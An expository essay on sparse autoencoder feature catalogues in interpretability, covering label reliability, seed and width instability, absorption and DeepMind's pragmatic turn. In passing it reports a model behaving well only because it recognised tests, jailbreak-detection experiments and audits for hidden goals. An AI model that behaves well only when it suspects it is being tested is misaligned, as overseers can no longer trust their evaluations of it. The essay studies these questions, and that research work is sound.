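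Brahe recorded angles. Followers of Ptolemy and of Copernicus agreed on what an angle was, so they could use the same figure for Mars while disagreeing about what moved. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, would object that all observation depends on theory, and the Kassel catalogue is an example, since a wrong figure for the Sun's distance introduced an error into it. But they also spell out how much theory goes into an SAE. Anyone who uses one assumes that features are sparse and correspond to directions. Anyone who uses Top-K or JumpReLU also assumes that a feature is rarely both weak and important. These assumptions are part of what the field is arguing about, whereas astronomers on both sides accepted the geometry behind Brahe's angles.

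A list can also leave out structure. Leask and colleagues mention a group of latents in GPT-2 whose combined activations for the days of the week form a circle. Separate entries for the days do not show this circle. Sharkey and colleagues think this could be a fundamental problem if understanding a network requires knowing how all its features are positioned relative to one another, and a smaller one if only near neighbours matter. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the related philosophical question of whether SAE features undermine holism, the view that meaning depends on relations within a whole system.

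### Concepts that people may not share

Even a perfect definition of a feature might not make a catalogue readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the set of concepts a machine uses, $C_M$, with the set humans understand, $C_H$. Concepts in both sets are already readable. The rest, $C_M \setminus C_H$, are unfamiliar, but people could learn many of them with effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the remainder alien concepts, which affect the machine's behaviour but which no human could understand.

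Interpretability depends on alien concepts being few or unimportant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this requirement as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In the strong form, humans can understand everything that is important for the behaviour of an intelligence within "some explanatory complexity class". In the weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the weak form as a precondition for the whole field but leave arguments for either form to future work. They also do not define the complexity class or say how to measure "most", so the principle itself needs some clarification.

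Yudkowsky expects it to fail. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that the contents of GPT-3 are very likely "incredibly alien", and would not translate well into human thinking even if researchers could see past the numbers. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers a similar doubt by comparing the field with biology. It argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up. This is a fair reason to keep looking, but it does not show that what researchers find will fit into human concepts, because they could read every number in a network and still be unable to translate it.

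Catalogues are poorly designed to reveal when a model uses concepts alien to us. A labelling model always writes its label in ordinary words, so a latent for an alien concept would get a plausible description like any other. The only warning would be a low score, which can equally result from a bad label or a latent that matches nothing in the model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) calls the relation between SAE features and human concepts an important open question.

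### Replies from the history of science

Soares's own examples suggest that concepts need not come first. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic effects, guided by an intuition that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell then put the content of that work into a few lines of mathematics. Soares tells the story to show how quickly a field can move once someone has made its ideas precise. But Maxwell had Faraday's notes to work from, and Faraday would have been wrong to try to settle the theory of electromagnetism before doing more experiments.

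Elhage and colleagues similarly warn against committing to a definition of a feature too early. They cite the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who showed how mathematicians kept revising their definitions as they worked on a proof. Sharkey and colleagues worry about foundations but agree that even confused concepts can be useful.

The best example from the field itself is superposition, which researchers proposed to explain neurons they had already observed. Elhage and colleagues then tested whether it could happen at all, using networks so small that they could decide in advance what the features were. The simplest case has two features, with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one number to store them in:

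$$h = x_1 - x_2, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = \max(h, 0), \qquad \hat{x}_2 = \max(-h, 0)$$

If only the first feature is present, at strength 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If both are present at 0.8, they cancel out and the network loses both. If each feature appears independently on one input in twenty, both appear together on only one input in 400, whereas a network that stored just one of them would miss the other on one input in twenty. In the experiments, networks started to store features in opposed pairs like this as the features became rarer.

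So observation came first and a clearer concept followed. Someone who wants to settle the concepts first can still point out that the observations were of particular neurons, and that the concept became clear in a toy model, without a catalogue of millions of features. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of the result would carry over to real networks. The episode supports going back and forth between data and theory, but it gives little support to building ever larger tables.

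Deconfusion also has a mixed record. In 2018 Soares listed MIRI's successes, including new decision theories, early statements of the problem of building an AI that accepts correction, and logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. None of these concerns the inside of a trained network. He acknowledged that outsiders would have to judge the newer work mostly by abstract argument, and MIRI had just decided to keep such work private by default. According to *AGI Ruin*, MIRI also never managed to specify mathematically an agent that accepts being switched off but does not seek it. Soares and Yudkowsky later came to see their alignment research as a failure.

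Part of the trouble may have been that much of the early theory treated an agent's beliefs and decision-making as separate parts, whereas a language model learns both together in the same weights. Careful work on concepts can go wrong when there is too little data to show which concepts are needed. It also has not produced the missing definition of a feature.

### What would count against this view

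If the concepts are too confused to support a catalogue, changing the autoencoder's width, sparsity penalty or training text should keep producing different lists, with no range of settings where the lists start to agree. Individual entries could still help with particular problems, as in the case of 9.11 and 9.9, but they should not be useful much beyond them. People should also mostly find things they already had words for.

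Agreement between methods that make different assumptions would be strong evidence against the view that the concepts should be settled first. If an SAE and a method that did not reward sparsity found the same units in the same model, it would be hard to call those units artefacts of the sparsity penalty. A general regularity of the kind that supporters of tabulation hope for would also count against the view, even if "feature" still had no definition. So would a pattern that passed Yudkowsky's test, provided a catalogue had led someone to it.

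## The case for judging catalogues by their use

A third group would leave the definition of a feature open and ask what people can do better with a catalogue than without one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which built Gemma Scope, made this case in an update to other researchers on 26 March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that SAEs clearly find far more structure than chance would produce. But anyone who types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia will see latents fire that fit no crisp explanation, and nobody has a list of the model's real features to check the latents against.

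Smith and colleagues think the latents of current SAEs are far from the standard set of concepts that many people hoped to find inside the model. They are unsure whether a model has "true concepts" at all, and they doubt that researchers need them. A decent approximation might be enough to debug a strange failure, or to find out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals.

If an approximation can be enough, it should already be useful. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with ambitious goals, they "should enable us to do something new today". The team therefore looked for a task that people outside interpretability cared about and that could be described without mentioning interpretability. Spotting users who are trying to get help with something harmful meets those criteria, whereas rebuilding activations from fewer latents matters only to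 someone who already wants an SAE. The SAE would have to compete with well-built simple methods, though the team would have found a close result encouraging.

They chose the harmful requests because they expected an SAE to have an edge there. The test data included jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training, of kinds missing from the training data. The linear probe was almost perfect on these new jailbreaks, and the classifiers built from latents did worse. The SAE had been expected to help because a linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it might rely on accidental patterns in the training examples, such as their punctuation. A classifier restricted to a few latents seemed more likely to rely on the concepts that mattered.

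### A lower priority and a larger catalogue

The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues say their own result would not have been enough to change course, but other groups had reported similar disappointments with probing, steering and making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The few clear successes mostly came from narrow or contrived tasks. The team argued that compelling uses should have been easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward, and they suspected that the field had over-invested in the method. They still expected SAEs to help explore unexplained behaviour, and they wanted further research to focus on the method's limitations instead of slightly better reconstruction.

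Nine months later the same team still released Gemma Scope 2, hoping others would find it useful. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, they suggest using it to find latents connected with a behavioural trait, to interpret directions found by other means, and to trace how a model reaches an answer. None of these uses requires the latents to be the model's true concepts. In the March work, the team had already tested two parts of the new suite's recipe, further training on chats and a penalty on latents that fire too often.

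The two decisions are compatible. Creating an SAE takes more resources than using it, so a company can do that first step for outsiders without making its own research depend on the results.

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team turned its reasoning into general advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which gives up complete reverse-engineering of networks as the main goal. It recommends that researchers choose a meaningful step towards making advanced AI go well, then use a "proxy task" on today's models to measure their progress. The team says it wasted time in 2024 by measuring SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity. After six months of this, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable, because nobody knew what a lower but non-zero error meant.

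Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, used the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, to argue for trying simple methods first.

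A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, one group of researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and ask another group to find it.

### How far one result should move anyone

However, the results of such tests are hard to interpret, as Smith and colleagues admit. They compare themselves to people with a hammer looking for a nail. SAEs may succeed because the task was hand-picked, or fail because it never suited them. Even several successes might not justify training them.

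They could not say why their own SAEs had performed worse. Perhaps harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case better training would not help. Perhaps the SAE had learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, and a better one would succeed. Or perhaps latents represent spurious patterns in a dataset as neatly as the ones that matter, so using only a few latents gives no protection. The team guessed that all three contributed.

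Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAEs with ordinary classifiers on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage. But they allow that even a dictionary of the model's true representations might help a classifier only slightly. A reader commenting on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the study's two lead authors, explained how this could happen. If a concept depends on fifty features of the model, a classifier limited to sixteen latents will miss most of them even if every latent is perfect, while a linear probe can add up all fifty. Someone in the same discussion accepted that SAEs might faithfully capture the model's own concepts rather than the ones people want, but pointed out that this would still make them much less useful in practice.

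Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to remove bias from classifiers, made a similar objection to the Google DeepMind result. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that this could be false no matter how good the SAE was. Nanda answered that the size of the gap was still a bad sign, because either harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or the SAE failed to find it.

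Losing to a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a catalogue's entries are wrong, and winning would not prove them right. For example, Kepler's first model of Mars predicted the planet's direction well and failed only on its distance. So several dissimilar tasks are a much better test than one. Google DeepMind similarly warns that a lie detector that catches only open admissions could do very well on a benchmark and still miss real deception.

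Some critics object to the whole approach. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that comparing interpretability work with methods that never look inside the model favors work that beats those methods, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the benefits of a theory before inventing it. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected curiosity may lead to the most important insights and wants part of the field to follow it, but thinks too many researchers already do.

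Brahe is a better example for the team than for its critics because his star catalogue was useful to others before Kepler published his laws.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues distinguish between detecting a known concept and discovering an unknown one, a distinction that would make the mixed results less puzzling. They point out that SAEs lose information, and that prompts are hard to beat at steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Neither problem counts against using an SAE to search for ideas.

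Errors also matter less in a search than in detection. Suppose a latent suggests that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. A researcher can then test the idea without the latent by labelling the headlines for surprise directly. A latent that misses a fifth of the headlines that express surprise could still prompt this discovery, though it would be a poor detector.

There are limits to how much error a search can absorb. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, worked out how good a label must be. Let Z record whether a latent fires on a text and Ẑ whether the text fits the latent's label. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with the property and texts without it. Then

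$$S(\hat{Z}) \ \geq\ S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(p, r)}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}$$

where p is the share of texts fitting the label on which the latent fires, and r is the share of texts activating the latent that fit the label. Suppose that 60 per cent of the headlines on which a latent fires do well, against 40 per cent of the rest, so S(Z) is 0.2. If the latent fires on 5 per cent of headlines and both shares are 0.95, δ is about 0.05, and the label must separate the headlines by at least 0.147. If both shares are 0.8, δ is 0.21 and the formula guarantees nothing.

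Movva and colleagues generated 60 hypotheses about three collections of real texts (headlines, speeches in Congress and restaurant reviews), and 45 were statistically significant, compared with 24 for the best rival method. However, they trained their SAEs on numerical summaries of those same texts, so this was a success for the method rather than for a published catalogue.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an existing dictionary, Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. They ran texts through Llama, recorded which latents fired on each, and looked for latents that were more common in one collection than in another. Because some of the labels were bad, they relabelled the 200 latents with the largest differences before turning them into hypotheses. A language model then checked every hypothesis against the texts. They found, for example,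 that Grok-4 points out ambiguities in a question more often than nine other leading models, by about 20 percentage points. Asking a language model to compare the answers directly cost two to eight times as much and revealed smaller differences.

Another test mixed ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, into 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations. A language model that read the same texts found the combinations only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

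Social scientists have taken up the idea too. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) treats training an SAE on outside text as the step that generates hypotheses, which researchers then test on their own data.

But these are mostly discoveries about texts. Jiang and colleagues used Llama to process texts that came mostly from other models or from people. Their results show that a catalogue can be a good index of what texts contain. A catalogue could do that without listing the units in which the model computes.

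### A division or a retreat

Movva and colleagues published their method of using SAEs for discovery in February 2025, before Google DeepMind's update, and the update mentions generating hypotheses about labelled texts as an encouraging sign. But supporters had once expected much more. In the exchange with Marks, Nanda said that the early hopes were to find unknown things, to represent them crisply and, ideally, to decompose the model completely. He said that finding unknown things remained promising but was "a weaker claim alone". Peng and colleagues defend the less ambitious part of the original programme.

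They also have a method to defend, since the same five people wrote the paper on hypothesis generation, so the support from Google DeepMind is more persuasive. Nanda and Lewis Smith, who had both signed the March update, co-authored the work with Jiang, and the team called SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" in its December post.

The boundary between known and unknown concepts is unclear, and having labelled examples may matter more than knowing the concept. Marks describes a classifier that has wrongly learned to rely on gender. The researcher knows which concept to remove but has no labelled data that isolates it, and can still remove it by using the latents' descriptions to pick out the relevant ones. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Discovery can also lead to detection. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses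 latents to find telltale signs of AI-written text, which then make strong classifiers.

If the distinction is sound, SAEs should keep producing more good ideas than serious rivals, and those ideas should survive checks that don't involve the latents. If it is mainly a retreat, the advantage should shrink whenever someone builds a better rival. Kantamneni and colleagues have already seen it shrink. They used SAE latents to find wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and to discover that the AI-written texts in another dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They then found both faults with an ordinary classifier. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the lead authors, adds that the SAE made the work considerably easier, and that their classifier method might miss a fault that was only the second or third strongest pattern in the data.

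So far the comparisons of texts favour the distinction, and the faulty datasets count somewhat against it. Part of the advantage in the comparisons is lower cost, and that part would shrink as language models became cheaper. A fairer test for a feature catalogue would be to discover something about a model. *AuditBench* (2026) sets up this kind of test by having an AI agent search other models for hidden behaviours with one extra tool at a time, either an SAE or an alternative such as automated conversations with the model.

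## Whether the entries describe real and stable parts of the model

Researchers have examined whether the labels in feature catalogues predict when latents fire, whether a second SAE finds the same latents, how much of the model the catalogues leave out, and whether an entry means what it seems to mean. Labels often predict when latents fire, but the other results are less reassuring.

### What a good label score shows

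Researchers usually rate a whole SAE by averaging the label scores of a random sample of its latents. Smith and colleagues point out that this average can be very misleading. They imagine an SAE in which almost every latent fires on one particular pair of neighbouring tokens, while the few others do all the useful reconstruction.

Suppose the activation has 2,300 numbers and the SAE has 100,000 latents. Of these, 97,700 fire on token pairs and have perfect labels with a score of 1. The other 2,300 fire on every token and have useless labels with a score of 0.5. The average is then about 0.99, yet on any given token a reader would see 2,300 unreadable latents and perhaps one readable one. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent's score $s_i$ by $p_i$, the share of tokens on which it fires:

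$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

In the example, this comes to just over 0.5. An SAE that bad would not be published, but milder cases are common. When Smith and colleagues compared several SAE designs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the ordinary averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages showed that nearly all designs became less readable as L0 rose. At every level of sparsity, the latents that fired most often tended to have the worst labels.

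Ordinary training does little to prevent such latents, because L0 is just the sum of all the firing frequencies. A latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to it as fifty latents that each fire on 1 per cent. Smith and colleagues therefore added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, which gives a penalty of the form

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i \left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

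where $p_0$ is the frequency at which the new term catches up with the old one. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the frequent latent costs 3λ and the fifty rare ones together cost 0.55λ. This largely eliminated latents that fired on more than about a tenth of tokens. Reconstruction got slightly worse, and the weighted label scores tended to improve.

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether their penalty had produced a better SAE. Training might have split each unreadable latent into several rarer, equally unreadable ones, or removed frequent latents that meant something. Gemma Scope 2 uses a similar penalty, and Google DeepMind found that the more frequent of the remaining latents still got slightly lower label scores in the 1-billion-parameter model.

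A high score also doesn't show where the readable pattern comes from. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on untrained copies with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the AUCs for the trained and random versions overlapped. To check that the test could fail, they also fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that the same word had a different input each time. The scores fell to about chance.

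This result is possible because even a random network turns the word "cat" into similar numbers each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for the word. "References to cats" would be an accurate label for that latent, although the network has learned nothing about cats. A label score can therefore show that a latent tracks something in the text, but not that the model learned to represent it or uses it.

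The latents of trained models may still be better than those of random ones. Heap and colleagues found that latents in the later layers of trained models fired on a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts. Most latents in the random models still fired on only one or a few tokens. The label scores also distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small.

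Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction throughout training. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) The labels of this SAE scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal one.

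The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a direction can stay at 0.8 similarity to its starting point and still learn a lot. A unit vector with that similarity can have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the SAE explained 58 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for the normal SAE.

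Even so, at one sparsity setting, the SAE with fixed random directions matched a normal one at detecting a known concept with the single best latent, and both were right 70 per cent of the time. The random SAE had 73,728 latents, so some were bound to line up with the concept by chance. When someone searches a catalogue for a concept and finds a latent that roughly fits, that match may also be due to chance.

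A good label also needs a latent that separates the different meanings of a word. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about teeth. They checked whether the latent that activated most strongly on the word changed only when the meaning did. On GPT-2 small, the oldest SAE design did best, followed by JumpReLU and then Top-K, although the newer designs give a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. The large public suites all use one of the two newer designs.

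### Changing the random seed

The closest equivalent to the agreement between Brahe and Kassel is a comparison of two SAEs that differ only in their random seed, which sets their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two such SAEs of width 32,768 on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

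Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared across seeds. For an SAE of width 131,000 on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Longer training increased the overlap, but wider SAEs overlapped less, which counts against the hope that larger catalogues will converge on the right list.

The latents without a close partner got lower label scores on average, but some of their labels were excellent. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. A reader who saw the first latent on Neuronpedia could not tell that an SAE trained with a different seed might lack it.

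Good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE's latents are stable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations from Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2 per cent of the latents closely matched a latent in the larger run, and with 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Yet the SAEs trained on small samples reconstructed activations nearly as well as the larger run, and in several settings they had higher label scores. Most of the SAEs in Gemma Scope were trained on 8 billion tokens, so they should be more stable than these.

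Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at which latents recur. They trained 96 SAEs of width 16,384 on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. On average, about three quarters of the 95 did. Most latents recurred either in nearly all of the other SAEs or in hardly any.

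The unstable latents were less important. They fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, against 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and more often responded to spelling, punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the unstable latents' labels and 11 per cent of the stable latents' labels. GPT-5 predicted from the label alone whether a latent was stable, with 88 per cent accuracy. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a random set of unstable latents, the reconstruction and the model's predictions worsened much less than when they switched off a quarter as many stable ones.

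Taken together, the unstable latents still covered much the same region of activation space in each SAE, so they were not just noise. In such a region, the catalogue records something real about the model, but how it divides the region into entries depends on the random seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to reduce this instability. They pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE of the usual width with the latents that had recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. However, the further training made some of the latents less stable, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

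A simpler improvement would be to print each latent's recurrence rate next to its label. Users of the first Gemma Scope can't calculate this rate from the release, because Google DeepMind started every SAE from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed also explains some of the agreement others have found between SAEs on neighbouring layers. In Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind added extra seeds for one combination of width and L0 at four layers of each model. Its technical paper doesn't report how many latents recur, but outside researchers can now measure this.

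### Changing the width

If SAEs found the model's own units, a wider SAE should keep a narrower SAE's entries and add the ones the narrower SAE missed. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested SAEs against this standard by moving latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the latent added information the narrower SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the narrower SAE already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

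In practice, they sorted latents by similarity, after checking that similarity roughly predicted the effect of adding a latent to a smaller SAE. For GPT-2, they compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Most of the rest were versions of latents in the smaller SAE. Some were narrower, which is known as feature splitting, and others combined several latents.

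Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent in Gemma Scope for tokens that start with a capital "L" and another for tokens that start with a small "l". This would mislead nobody, since both are easy to find and a user may want one or both. To measure splitting, they trained a classifier on the best latent for a letter and then added more latents one at a time. *Tree SAE* (2026), which uses the same test, counts a split when an extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. The F1 score combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

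Combined latents, like the one for blue squares, are more of a problem. Leask and colleagues looked for them by training a second SAE, with only 2,304 latents, on the decoder directions of a first one with 49,152. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its latents, which is how they broke the Einstein latent into parts. As a check, they gave GPT-4o mini the labels of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

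However, the second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found do not fully account for them. The experiments also show only that these SAEs failed to find canonical units, and Leask and colleagues are unsure whether such units exist. They advise trying several widths and using whichever suits the task, which is sensible but gives little guidance to anyone who wants a table of the model itself.

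### What the catalogues leave out

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* tested completeness directly. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the paper found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in its largest dictionary, which had 34 million. The model might have represented the remaining boroughs with combinations of other features, or the dictionary might have missed them.

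With artificial data, researchers know exactly what an SAE should find. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Top-K recovered 43 per cent of the directions, while JumpReLU, Matryoshka and one other design recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. If real models behave similarly, a catalogue will be worst at covering rare concepts, which may include much of what safety researchers want to find. The percentages may not carry over to real models, however, because the artificial directions occurred independently of one another and real features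 do not.

Widening an SAE reduces its error by less and less. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained, going from 768 to 98,304 latents reduced the squared error from 2.72 to 1.14, but the last doubling reduced it by only 0.07.

Some researchers call what an SAE leaves unexplained "dark matter". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that Engels and colleagues could predict much of an SAE's error from the original activation with a linear formula. This part of the error is therefore systematic. Missing latents would produce such errors, but other faults could too. Google DeepMind's list of open problems for Gemma Scope 2 includes the possibility that some features are not directions. An SAE of the usual kind, however wide, could not give such a feature a single entry.

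### Latents with holes in them

A stable, well-labelled entry can also mislead readers. Chanin and colleagues studied a Gemma Scope latent that seemed to fire on tokens starting with "S" and detected them with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most of these tokens but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe found its first letter in the activation.

Instead, a latent that responds to variants of the word "short" fired. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about the same amount. When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model became much less likely to give the right first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, switching it off no longer had much effect. So the model did represent the first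 letter of "short", but anyone who relied on the obvious catalogue entry would have concluded that it did not.

This fault is called feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty encourages it. In a simple case, the activation on "short" is $s + w$, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ is the direction specific to "short". With one latent for each direction, the SAE reconstructs this activation exactly using two active latents, at a penalty of 2λ. It can reconstruct it equally well with one active latent, at a penalty of only λ, if the "short" latent takes on the direction $s + w$ and the "starts with S" latent learns not to fire on that word. The penalty can be reduced in the same way whenever one feature always occurs with a more general one, as "cat" does with "animal".

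Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or sparsity did not get rid of it. Label scores are unlikely to reveal it, because a random sample of passages on which the "S" latent does not fire will rarely contain the word "short". The same problem would be much more serious in a latent for deception, which could fire on all the familiar examples and miss a particular kind of deception that had its own latent.

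Matryoshka training was designed to fix this. In the version by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAE is penalised for the error of every nested group of latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and M is the list of group sizes. Suppose that the "starts with S" latent is in a small early group and the "short" latent is not. If $s$ and $w$ have length 1 and are at right angles, the early group's squared error on "short" is 1 when the "S" latent fires and 2 when it stays silent. The silence that saved λ before now has a cost.

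In a toy model with known features, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAE had a significantly lower absorption rate than other designs and slightly worse reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method does not guarantee that the same latents recur from one training run to the next. The method also did little to improve completeness in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. Google DeepMind used it throughout Gemma Scope 2, but the suite's technical paper does not report absorption rates.

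### When one direction dominates

Delisle and Tan describe a fault that affects both the entries and the usual measures of quality. In many language models, a few activation values become enormous at certain tokens, largely regardless of the text's content. These massive activations can put most of the variance along a single direction. In the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, that direction accounted for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance.

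An SAE that rebuilds this one direction well will appear to explain nearly everything. If the direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost exactly, then

$$U_{\text{total}} \approx (1 - w_1)\, U_{\text{rest}}$$

where each U is a share of variance left unexplained. For Qwen 2.5 7B, their SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction, where most of the information about the text should be.

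The dominant direction also produces unstable latents. Suppose it is (1, 0) and the SAE must reconstruct the activation (12, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) can do this by firing at strength 12. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also do it by firing at strength 10 each, because their second components cancel. Top-K training does not favor the single latent as long as the number of active latents stays within K, so different seeds can produce different sets. If a researcher then switches off the first latent of the pair, the activation becomes (6, −8). This does a lot of damage to the model, which makes the latent look very important.

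Researchers often choose which latents to study by measuring how much a model's predictions suffer without them. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents in each model this way. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Gerasimov and colleagues found, also in GPT-2, that stable latents account for most of the effect on predictions. Both findings can be true because the latents that split the dominant direction among themselves make up only about 1 per cent of an SAE, so they are rare in a large random sample even though they fill most of a top-50 list.

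Delisle and Tan made the top latents more stable by removing the dominant direction from the activations before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Putting the new SAE's output into the model also did up to 44 per cent less damage to its predictions. A penalty on the strength of the latents helps too, because it penalises two latents at strength 10 more than one at strength 12. The early SAEs had such a penalty, and their top latents were stable.

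The study's own SAEs were small and trained on only 5 million tokens. The two Gemma 2 models hardly had the problem, since 87 and 92 per cent of their top 50 latents recurred across seeds even without the repair. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is about twice the overall figure, a much smaller distortion than in Qwen. The repair also does little for the SAE as a whole, where only 44 to 68 per cent of latents recur across seeds with or without the dominant direction.

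## Whether catalogued features beat simple probes and prompts on known concepts

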